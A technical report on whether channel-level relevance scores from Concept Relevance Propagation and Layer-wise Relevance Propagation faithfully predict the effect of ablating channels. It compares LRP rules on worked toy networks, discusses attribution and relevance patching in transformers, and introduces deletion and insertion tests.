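# Testing whether channel-level concept relevances are faithful to a neural network

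## What a channel's relevance is and what would make it faithful

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) is a technique for explaining a single prediction of a neural network in terms of features inside the network, such as "fur" or "eye" for an image that the network classifies as a dog. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). Many explanation methods produce a heatmap, which marks the input pixels that contributed to the prediction. But a heatmap that highlights a bird's head doesn't show whether the colour of the eye or the shape of the beak mattered. For each internal feature, CRP adds a number, called the feature's relevance, and a separate heatmap. The numbers come from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), an older method that Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in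 2015.

A relevance score is a claim about the network that can be false. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model computes, regardless of how convincing it looks. The tests that can assess faithfulness depend on how the scores are computed.

### Channels as concepts

A convolutional layer, the main building block of image classifiers, consists of learned filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the layer's input, and its outputs at all positions form a two-dimensional map called a channel. A layer with $n$ filters, each applied at $h \times w$ positions, outputs $h \times w \times n$ numbers. The number of channels can be large. For example, one layer of the object detector YOLOv6 has 512. In a dense layer, where every neuron receives input from all neurons in the layer below, a single neuron serves as a channel.

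One reason to treat each channel as one concept is that its filter applies the same weights at every position. The filter therefore measures the same thing everywhere, so the channel plausibly stands for one kind of visual feature. Many studies have also found individual units that respond to things people can recognise, from textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) give a more practical reason in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, which extends CRP to object detection and image segmentation. They point out that one concept per channel is the finest division available.

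Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that treating each channel as one concept is a simplification. Several filters may encode the same concept, or a concept may correspond to a direction that mixes many channels. In this report, "concept" therefore means whatever a channel responds to, whether or not a person has a word for it.

### How LRP passes a score backwards

LRP needs one ordinary forward pass. Unit $i$ in one layer has activation $a_i$ and connects to unit $j$ in the next layer with weight $w_{ij}$. Its contribution to $j$ is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. The contributions add up to $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$, and a nonlinear function turns the sum into the activation $a_j$. In most image models that function is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

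The backward pass starts at the output. The user picks a class, say "dog", and takes the network's raw score for it (the value before the softmax turns scores into probabilities) as the relevance of that output unit. All other output units get zero. Each unit $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and each input adds up what it receives:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

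The procedure repeats layer by layer down to the pixels. Because the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ sum to one for every $j$, the total does not change on the way:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = \sum_j R_j.$$

This property, called conservation, lets a user read relevance as a share of the class score. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that it holds only approximately in real networks, because bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, take some of the relevance, and some versions of LRP discard a little by design.

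Conservation constrains the total relevance but leaves its division open. It therefore does not ensure that a concept's relevance corresponds to its impact on the inference, although Achtibat and colleagues write that it does. The flat rule, a variant of LRP, gives every input of a unit an equal share of that unit's relevance, regardless of weights and activations. This rule conserves relevance perfectly, but if applied in every layer, it would produce scores that carry no information about what the network had learned.

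### The rules, and what they do with negative contributions

The basic split works poorly when contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has relevance 1 and two inputs, which contribute +5 and −4, so that $z_j = 1$. The basic formula assigns the inputs relevances of 5 and −4. Over many layers, such cancellations produce large scores of both signs, and the result looks like noise. Researchers have proposed several replacement formulas, called LRP rules. The table applies four of them to this example, with $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.25. The superscript + means that negative values count as zero.

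| Rule | $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ | Input contributing +5 | Input contributing −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$ | 5 | −4 |
| LRP-ε | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$ | 4 | −3.2 |
| LRP-γ | $\dfrac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_i z_{ij}^+} R_j$ | 2.78 | −1.78 |
| LRP-z+ | $\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_i z_{ij}^+} R_j$ | 1 | 0 |

LRP-0 is the basic split and treats positive and negative contributions alike. LRP-ε also keeps both signs but enlarges the denominator, which shrinks the scores most where contributions cancel. In the example, the ε term absorbs the missing 0.2 of relevance. When ε is tiny, as it often is in practice (Dreyer and colleagues mention $10^{-6}$ as a software default), LRP-ε behaves almost exactly like LRP-0.

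LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, which reduces the influence of negative ones without removing them. The formula can become unstable when $z_j$ is negative, so Dreyer and colleagues use a version that favours negative contributions in that case. As γ grows without limit, the rule becomes LRP-z+, which drops negative contributions. LRP-z+ is also called LRP-α1β0, because it is the case α = 1, β = 0 of a rule with separate coefficients α and β for positive and negative contributions.

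Because LRP-z+ drops negative contributions, it yields no negative relevance in the hidden layers when the class score is positive and the activations are ReLU, so it cannot mark a channel as evidence against the class. Samek and colleagues list a meaningful sign among the properties they want from a faithful explanation, yet they also suggest first trying LRP-α1β0 in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to tune.

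Most users combine rules in a composite, which assigns different rules to different parts of the network. It usually has a rule close to LRP-0 near the output and a more strongly filtering one closer to the input, where many stacked nonlinear layers make individual positive and negative effects hard to separate. The composite in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, uses the basic rule in the dense layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle and a special rule for pixel values near the input.

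A channel's relevance is thus not fully defined until the rule is specified. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count the conservation rule among five modelling choices behind such methods and conclude more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions. A fair comparison of rules has to use the same network throughout. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) does this by applying four rules to one trained model, so any difference in the explanations comes from the rule.

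### From units to channel scores and heatmaps

In a convolutional layer, LRP gives relevance to every position $(p, q)$ of every channel $c$. The channel's score is the sum over positions:

$$R_c = \sum_{p,q} R_{(p,q,c)}.$$

Summing a channel's relevance over the image discards where the relevance was. A channel with strong positive relevance on one object and strong negative relevance on another can sum to nearly zero, as would a channel that did not contribute.

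None of this requires CRP. Any LRP backward pass produces these intermediate values on its way to the pixels, and researchers mostly ignored them because nobody knew what the hidden units stood for. What CRP adds is a mask. At the chosen layer it sets the relevance of all channels except the selected ones to zero and then lets the backward pass continue:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot \delta_{jc} \cdot R_j,$$

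where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to the selected channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The relevance that reaches the pixels has all passed through that channel, and it forms the channel's own heatmap. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) had already described such filtering in their tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. Users can combine masks: two channels selected in the same layer act like a logical "or", and selections in different layers act like "and", as in "dog and fur".

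The ordinary LRP heatmap is the sum of these single-channel heatmaps, and it can mislead about which channel has the most relevance. In one example from Achtibat and colleagues, the dog's eye stands out in the ordinary heatmap, although the "fur" channel has more relevance in total. The eye's relevance is concentrated on far fewer pixels, so each one is brighter.

The mask affects only the backward pass. It leaves the network's activations and output unchanged, so a CRP heatmap is not the result of an experiment on the network. Ablation, by contrast, replaces a channel's activation with a fixed value, usually zero, and reruns the rest of the model.

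A channel's score is its ordinary LRP relevance, which is complete once the backward pass reaches the channel's layer. It therefore depends only on the rules between the output and that layer. The channel's heatmap also depends on every rule below that layer, so a special rule for the first layer can change the heatmap greatly without changing the score. An experiment that ablates channels in order of relevance tests only the scores, and its result would be the same even if the heatmap for "fur" marked the wrong pixels.

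### Rival scores

Relevance has to compete with simpler ways of ranking channels, which also serve as baselines in the experiments.

- Maximum activation is the channel's highest value at any position, and mean activation is its average over positions. Both need only the forward pass.
- The gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to the channel's activations. It measures how much the output would respond to a small change. Montavon and colleagues describe this as an answer to what would make an image more or less a car, when the user wanted to know what makes it a car.
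- Input×Gradient multiplies each activation by its gradient. The product is large only where the feature is present and the output is sensitive to it.
- Guided Backpropagation is a modified gradient. On the way back through each nonlinearity it sets negative values to zero, which gives cleaner pictures, but its scores do not add up to the output.

Input×Gradient is a closer relative of LRP than its name suggests. Take a ReLU network without bias terms and suppose that each active unit $j$ in some layer has relevance $R_j = a_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to $a_j$. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1. An active ReLU unit has $a_j = z_j$, so LRP-0 gives the layer below

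$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j = a_i g_i,$$

which is again activation times gradient. (Inactive units have zero relevance and pass none on.) LRP-0 and Input×Gradient then coincide in every layer, and LRP-ε with a tiny ε comes very close, a link that Sarpong and Commey also list. When these scores perform alike in an experiment, the agreement is no independent confirmation of either. The methods part company once a composite brings in LRP-γ or LRP-z+.

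### Presence and use

A channel's activation indicates whether its feature is present in the input, while its relevance is meant to indicate whether the network used that feature for a particular output. For a given image, the activation is fixed, but the relevance depends on which class the user asks about. This difference matters most in scenes with several objects. For example, when a detector finds a horse, the most active channels may be ones that respond to the rider.

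Achtibat and colleagues give an example from VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. Four filters in one layer (7, 94, 357 and 446) all respond to buttons and keys, and their activation maps look partly alike on any one image. For the class "remote control", filters 7 and 94, which represent round buttons, receive mostly positive relevance, while filter 357, which represents a keyboard layout, receives negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs are almost reversed. Filter 446 is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard" but receives no relevance in the remote-control image, even though it is active there. Ranking the filters by activation would not show these differences.

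The example shows that relevance and activation can disagree, and it suggests a plausible story about fine distinctions between devices. It does not show that relevance is right, because the only evidence that the network did not use filter 446 for the remote control is the relevance score itself.

### What "faithful" can mean

Human judgement is a poor substitute for an independent check. Achtibat and colleagues asked groups of 25 online participants to decide from explanations whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. With CRP, participants recognised a real influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled one out 72.6% of the time. With Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method that averages gradients between a reference input and the actual one, the rates were 53.7% and 49.7%, close to chance. Yet the Integrated Gradients group reported the highest confidence, around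 77%. The study shows that people could draw correct conclusions from CRP's output, but it does not isolate the effect of the relevance scores, because participants also saw heatmaps and example images.

Papers that call channel relevances faithful may be making any of three claims. The most common is that removing a channel with high relevance should change the output a great deal. Samek and colleagues reason that disturbing the relevant features should harm the prediction, and Dreyer and colleagues apply this idea to channels by setting them to zero. Ablating single channels tests the claim directly. Deletion and insertion curves, which track the output as channels are removed or restored in order of relevance, test the ranking, as does pruning, which permanently removes low-ranked channels.

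The claim is hard to satisfy even in the two-input example. Suppose the unit is a ReLU and its activation of 1 is the network's output. Removing the input that contributes +5 leaves −4, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output falls by 1. LRP-z+ gave this input a relevance of 1, which matches the fall, while LRP-0 gave it 5. Removing the other input raises the output from 1 to 5. That rise of 4 matches the relevance of −4 from LRP-0, but LRP-z+ gave this input 0. Neither rule gives the correct effect for both removals, and a real network contains millions of such units.

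A different claim is that the score depends on what the network learned. The flat rule fails this requirement by construction when every layer uses it. Other scores can be checked with the model-randomisation test, which replaces learned weights with random ones to see whether the explanation changes. Sarpong and Commey list failures of such sanity checks among the common problems of attribution methods. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a score is faithful, because a formula that scrambled the weights into arbitrary numbers would also change strongly under randomisation, yet be useless for predicting the effect of removing a channel.

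The remaining claim is that a channel's label, such as "fur" or "watermark", describes what the channel contributed. Readers of a CRP explanation take it that way, but a person chose the label after looking at example images, and it can be wrong even when the relevance score is correct. One example is filter 361 in another layer of VGG-16, which Achtibat and colleagues came across when examining a photograph of a safe with a watermark. Images that strongly activate the filter suggested the label "white strokes", while images in which it had high relevance suggested "written characters". The filter also supports "mop", "whistle" and "can opener", classes whose pictures often carry similar watermarks. For "puma" it picks up the whiskers, and for "spiderweb" the web. Setting the filter to zero changes the output by the same amount whatever its label, so an ablation experiment that ignores labels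 cannot support one. A test of the label needs a prediction derived from it, for instance that removing a "watermark" channel lowers the score for "safe" when the photograph has a watermark and leaves it unchanged when there is none.

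## Does relevance predict the effect of removing one channel?

A channel's relevance equals the amount by which the class score would fall without that channel if the relevance is computed with the LRP-0 rule and only a linear layer separates the channel from the output. Readers often interpret relevance this way in other cases too, but there it is at best an estimate of the fall, and it can be several times too large or have the wrong sign.

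### Conservation allows contradictory answers

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has three channels with one position each, whose activations are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3. Two ReLU units combine the channels, and the output is a weighted sum of the units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2A - C) = 1, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(B + C) = 4, \qquad f = 4h_1 + h_2 = 8.$$

The backward pass starts with a relevance of 8 at the output, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ receive 4 each because they contributed equally. At $h_1$, A contributed +4 and C contributed −3, which add up to 1. LRP-0 gives A 4/1 × 4 = 16 and C −3/1 × 4 = −12. At $h_2$, B contributed 1 and C contributed 3, so they receive 1 and 3. C's total is −12 + 3 = −9. LRP-z+ leaves out C's negative contribution to $h_1$, so A receives all 4 of that unit's relevance and C receives only the 3 from $h_2$. The flat rule's equal shares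 give A 2, B 2 and C 4.

Ablating each channel in turn shows its real effect on the output. Without A, $h_1$ drops to 0 and the output is 4. Without B, $h_2$ drops to 3 and the output is 7. Without C, $h_1$ rises to 4, $h_2$ falls to 1, and the output is 17.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 16 | 1 | −9 | 8 |
| LRP-z+ | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Flat rule | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Actual fall in the output | 4 | 1 | −9 | −4 |

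All three rules conserve relevance, but their values for channel A differ by up to a factor of eight, and their values for channel C differ in sign. LRP-0 correctly predicts the effect of removing C but overstates the effect of removing A fourfold. LRP-z+ is correct for A but gives C positive relevance, which marks it as evidence for the class, even though removing C more than doubles the output.

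No rule that conserves relevance could give the right effect for all three channels. As the sums in the last column show, the scores from such a rule must add up to 8, but the actual effects add up to −4. When channels interact, the effects of removing each one separately need not add up to the output.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treat the same freedom in general terms. They describe relevance as a flow through the network, with as much leaving each hidden unit as enters it, and prove that every such flow delivers the full class score to the inputs. They also prove that an LRP rule gives the only flow whose proportions match a chosen reference, such as the positive contributions for LRP-z+. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a reference, and they note that their theorem does not single out one reference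 or guarantee a faithful result.

Their measurements on VGG-16 support this for pixels. On 200 photographs, all the rules they tried conserved the class score up to rounding error. They blurred square patches of each image, once from the most relevant patch to the least and once in the opposite order, and measured faithfulness as the area between the two curves. LRP-z+ scored 0.431 and LRP-0 scored 0.053, barely above a random map's −0.001.

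### Relevance as a first-order estimate

LRP-0 has a clear relationship to removal, even though it failed for channel A. Suppose that the class score $f$ changed in proportion to the activations $a_{pqc}$ of channel $c$ at positions $(p,q)$, all the way down to zero. The fall caused by zeroing the channel would then be

$$f(a) - f(a \text{ with channel } c \text{ at zero}) \approx \sum_{p,q} a_{pqc}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{pqc}}.$$

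The right-hand side is Input×Gradient summed over the channel. In a ReLU network without bias terms, this sum equals the channel's LRP-0 relevance. LRP-0 is therefore a first-order estimate of the effect of ablation, extrapolated linearly from the slope of the output at the current activations.

Gibaru and Nyiri extend the equality to networks with biases and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. They treat each bias as an extra unit with the value 1 that receives its own relevance. In VGG-16, these bias units receive on average 92% of the class score under LRP-0, compared with 16% under LRP-z+. The pixel relevances under LRP-0 therefore add up to only a small part of the score.

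The straight-line estimate fails when a ReLU switches on or off between the channel's current activation and zero. In the example, LRP-0 estimates the effect of removing A as if $h_1$ could fall from 1 to −3, which would lower the output by 16. The ReLU stops the fall at 0, so the output drops by only 4. Removing C raises $h_1$, so the ReLU stays linear and the estimate is exact.

For a single active ReLU unit without a bias, it's possible to say how far each rule can be off. Let the unit's activation be $h$, let its relevance equal $h$, and let $P$ be the sum of its positive contributions. Removing an input with a positive contribution $z$ lowers the activation by $z$ or by $h$, whichever is smaller. LRP-0 gives the input $z$ and LRP-z+ gives it $zh/P$, and since neither $z$ nor $h$ can exceed $P$,

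$$\frac{zh}{P} \;\le\; \min(z, h) \;\le\; z.$$

At such a unit, LRP-z+ never overstates the effect of a supporting input, and LRP-0 never understates it. For an opposing input, LRP-0 gives the exact effect, while LRP-z+ gives zero. These guarantees no longer hold when a channel reaches the output through several units, as C does.

The error also depends on how close a unit is to its threshold. The next table keeps B = 1 and C = 3 but lowers A slightly, which switches $h_1$ off. Each cell lists the values for A, B and C in that order.

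| Activation of A | LRP-0 | LRP-z+ | Actual fall in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16, 1, −9 | 4, 1, 3 | 4, 1, −9 |
| 1.6 | 12.8, 1, −9 | 0.8, 1, 3 | 0.8, 1, −9 |
| 1.4 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, −8.2 |

At A = 1.6, LRP-0 ranks A far above B, although removing B lowers the output more. At A = 1.4, $h_1$ is off. Neither rule sends relevance through an inactive unit, so neither accounts for C keeping $h_1$ off. LRP-0 is then wrong about C in the same way that LRP-z+ is in every row.

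Between the last two rows, A's LRP-0 relevance jumps from about 12 to 0 as A's activation passes 1.5. The actual effect of removing the channel cannot jump, because the outputs with and without it both change continuously. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that LRP-0 has such jumps wherever a ReLU unit that matters to the output switches on, and that LRP-z+ stays continuous there. Any rule can jump when a different input wins a max-pooling step. They also looked for the instability in VGG-16 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The noise switched a median of 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU units. It changed the LRP-0 pixel map by 1.5% and the LRP-z+ map by 0.06%.

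### When only a linear layer follows

Some image classifiers average each channel of their last convolutional layer over all positions and feed the averages into a single linear layer. ResNets, a common family of classifiers, work this way. If $\bar a_c$ is the average activation of channel $c$ and $w_c$ its weight for the chosen class, the class score is

$$f = b + \sum_c w_c \bar a_c.$$

In this layer, removing channel $c$ lowers the score by exactly $w_c \bar a_c$, whichever other channels are present. Input×Gradient gives the same value because the gradient is constant. Integrated Gradients with zero as its reference input does too, since it averages that constant gradient. LRP-0 also gives this value if the bias $b$ keeps its own share of the relevance.

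After $k$ deletions, the class score has fallen by the sum of $w_c \bar a_c$ over the removed channels. This sum is largest when the removed channels are the $k$ with the largest values, so deleting channels in descending order of $w_c \bar a_c$ gives the lowest possible deletion curve at every step. By the same argument, inserting them in that order gives the highest possible insertion curve. LRP-0, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and single-channel ablation all rank channels this way, so no other method can beat them on either test.

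The theorem matters beyond CRP because many concept methods rely on the same estimates. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, divides concept-based explanation into extracting concepts and estimating their importance. It shows that the importance estimates implicitly use attribution methods, the family that includes Input×Gradient. Such methods will tie when compared at a linear final layer, even if they differ elsewhere.

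LRP-z+ is not among the optimal methods. Suppose that three channels contribute 6, 3 and −1 to a class score of 8. LRP-z+ gives them relevances of 5.33, 2.67 and 0. It ranks the supporting channels correctly, but if several channels opposed the class, it would give each of those 0. Their order would then be arbitrary, even though removing them would raise the score by different amounts.

The theorem holds for the raw class score but does not carry over to the softmax probability, which also depends on how each removal changes the scores of the other classes. It also does not apply to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, because the network has three dense layers after that layer, with ReLUs between them.

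### What quantity a concept's relevance is

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) defines relevance in terms of walks rather than as the effect of a removal. A walk is a path through the network that visits one neuron in each layer. Its relevance is the relevance of the output multiplied by the share that the LRP rule passes on at each step.

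A channel's relevance for a class is the sum over all walks that pass through the channel and end at the output for that class. Each pixel value in a CRP heatmap includes only the walks that also start at that pixel. After division by the total, these sums add and multiply like probabilities. A concept's relevance corresponds to the joint probability that a walk passes through this channel and ends at this class. Unlike probabilities, normalized relevances can be negative or greater than one. In the three-channel example, A's share of the output under LRP-0 is 16/8, or 200%.

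The definition explains why LRP-z+ gave C the wrong sign. C lies on two walks. Under LRP-0, the walk through $h_1$ has a relevance of −12 and the one through $h_2$ has a relevance of 3. LRP-z+ sets the relevance of the walk through $h_1$ to zero, so only the supporting walk through $h_2$ remains.

Xiong and colleagues compared their scores with interventions, but they tested interactions between units in different layers. For a channel $c$ and a unit $h$ in a later layer, the measured interaction is

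$$f - f_{\setminus c} - f_{\setminus h} + f_{\setminus c, h},$$

where the subscripts mark what has been removed. For C and $h_1$ in the example this gives 8 − 17 − 4 + 1 = −12, exactly the LRP-0 relevance of the walk that joins them. For A and $h_1$ it gives 8 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 4, where LRP-0 has 16 and LRP-z+ has 4. The errors found for single channels thus reappear at the level of walks.

Xiong and colleagues compared the relevance of pairs of units in two layers with the measured interactions. In a small dense network trained on handwritten digits, using LRP-0, the correlation was 0.947, where 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means none. It dropped to 0.447 when they included the input layer, so that three layers interacted. For channels in VGG-16, on 100 ImageNet photographs, the correlation was 0.528, using LRP-z+ in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε in the dense ones.

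The 0.528 result supports only the narrow conclusion that relevance summed over the walks that connect certain channels contains some information about how those channels work together. It doesn't measure the accuracy of ordinary concept relevance. One baseline in the experiment was the actual fall in the output after removing the channels together, and its correlation with the interactions was only 0.043. Because a real ablation scores close to zero on this measure, the measure can't show how well relevance predicts an ablation.

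Gibaru and Nyiri traced which channels carried the relevance of an animal's head in 200 photographs of cats and dogs. Under LRP-z+, half of the head's relevance passed through a median of 24 of the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Under a new rule, which sends more of a strongly active unit's relevance to its positive contributions, the median was 31. They write that such shares describe the flow of relevance under the chosen rule and "are not a causal test of the units".

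### How well the estimates match real interventions

The most direct comparisons between estimated and measured effects come from research on transformers, the architecture of most language models. These comparisons test layers, attention heads and neurons. None tests channels that stand for visual concepts, and the mathematics carries over to such channels more easily than the numerical results do.

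Activation patching is the exact intervention in this field. Researchers run the model on an original input and on a slightly different one. They then rerun the original, overwriting one component's activation with its value from the second input, and record how much the output changes. Ablation overwrites the activation with zero instead. Each component needs its own run, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

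Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a gradient. If $a$ is the component's original activation and $a'$ the value from the second input, the estimated change is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}.$$

Setting $a'$ to zero turns the attribution-patching estimate into Input×Gradient with a minus sign. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 relevance equals Input×Gradient, so a channel's relevance is the attribution-patching estimate of how far the output would fall if the channel were zero.

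In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. LRP relevance can be written as the activation times this coefficient, and their method, Relevance Patching (RelP), multiplies the coefficient by $(a' - a)$. They tested it on sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". In the second input, the two names swap roles. The output measure was the difference between the two names' raw scores.

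The table gives the correlation with activation patching over 100 pairs of such prompts, first for the gradient and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between words, and dense layers (MLPs) process each word position separately.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
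| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
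| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

RelP came closer to the measured effects than the gradient estimate did in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gradient was slightly closer for the attention output of GPT-2 small. RelP's improvement was largest for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, where the gradient estimate was practically unrelated to the measured effect. RelP did poorly on Qwen2-7B, where its correlations with the measured effects were between 0.549 and 0.622.

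This test is easier than predicting the effect of a single channel, for two reasons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all the numbers in a component's output vector, so errors in individual numbers could cancel. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all ten times too large would still correlate perfectly. That wouldn't affect a ranking, but it would mislead someone who reads relevance as how much the score would drop.

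It also matters which rules produced the gain. In the linear layers RelP used plain LRP-0, and it used no special rule for attention. It departed from the gradient mainly in two other places. Transformers rescale activations by their standard deviation, a step called layer normalisation, and RelP treats that standard deviation as a constant. They also use smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU, which multiply a value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the value itself. RelP treats this factor as constant too. (For the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models it added a rule that splits relevance where two signals multiply.)

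For an ordinary ReLU, the factor is 0 or 1 and already constant on either side of the threshold, so the special treatment changes nothing. In a network like VGG-16, which has ReLUs and no layer normalisation, RelP with these rules would be identical to attribution patching. RelP's success in language models is therefore no evidence that LRP-0 beats the gradient in such networks.

ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image classifier, does use GELU and layer normalisation. Gibaru and Nyiri applied LRP-0 to it with the same two simplifications and found that its pixel scores no longer resembled those of Input×Gradient, with a rank correlation of 0.12. In their patch-blurring test, LRP-0 scored 0.216 and Input×Gradient scored 0.063. This suggests that the advantage may extend to image models with these components, although the test evaluated pixel scores and blurred many patches in sequence, rather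 than removing one channel.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested units closer to concepts, the features from sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. In Pythia-70M, they kept the features selected for matching verbs to subjects and replaced the rest with their average values. RelP's selections preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those of Integrated Gradients, which needed ten integration steps. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The experiment tested whole selections, so it doesn't show whether the estimate for any one feature was right.

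#### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error of the gradient estimate itself. With $\delta = a' - a$, they expand the effect of a patch as

$$f(a + \delta) - f(a) = \nabla f \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term. The curvature term depends mostly on how later layers respond to the patch, and hardly on the nonlinearity of the patched component. In three models the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Channel A fits this diagnosis, since its error comes entirely from the ReLU in the layer above.

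Their correction adds the curvature term, which requires one more backward pass. A multi-step version divides the patch into smaller steps and corrects each one. They report the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. For the name-completion task in Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 19.78% with attribution patching, 8.42% with the single correction and 3.54% with five steps.

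The correction doesn't always reduce the error. In Pythia-410M, on the same task, the single-step version raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%, because the patch was too large for a quadratic approximation. Using five steps lowered it to 18.03%. On factual questions, even five steps only reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B to 48.69%, from 53.19% with the plain gradient.

These errors also affect rankings. One attention head in GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest real effect in the name-completion task, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the size of the curvature term relative to the gradient estimate to flag estimates that may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged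 estimates were that far off.

The curvature term cannot correct LRP-0 in a ReLU network, because the network is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they don't exist. For channel A, the single-step correction is therefore zero and the estimate stays at 16. Smaller steps do help, because the slope is recalculated at each one. With five steps of length 0.4 from A = 2 down to 0, the slope is 8 at the start of the first two steps and zero afterwards. The estimate is then 2 × 8 × 0.4 = 6.4, much closer to the true value of 4.

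#### Agreement varies between models

How closely gradient estimates match measured effects can differ greatly between networks. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the layers that generate the robot's movements. For GR00T N1.7, the gradient estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects measured by activation patching. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, not significantly different from zero.

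The worst failures in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. In several layers, the estimated effect was near zero or slightly positive while the measured effect was strongly negative. Leaving those instructions out raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't explain the whole discrepancy. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over the layers between the patch and the output. They used the plain gradient, not LRP, so we don't know whether RelP would have done better.

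For an image classifier, it is often practical to measure the exact effect of removing each channel. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so measuring every single-channel effect for one photograph takes 512 reruns of the few layers above it. Anyone who wants to use relevance to predict these effects can check the predictions on a sample of images in their own network, and needs to estimate the effects from relevance only when surveying many layers or very large datasets.

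## How deletion and insertion tests are run and what can mislead them

Deletion and insertion tests check a whole ranking of channels. A deletion test removes the channels of a layer one after another, most relevant first, without putting any back. An insertion test starts with all of them removed and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the class score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. Both tests depend only on the order of the channels, not on the size of their relevances.

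### From pixels to channels

The idea is as old as LRP. In their 2015 paper, Bach and colleagues changed the pixels of an image in order of relevance and recorded the classifier's score, a procedure now called pixel flipping. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) extended it from single pixels to small regions. Its summary measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in the score over $L$ steps:

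$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right),$$

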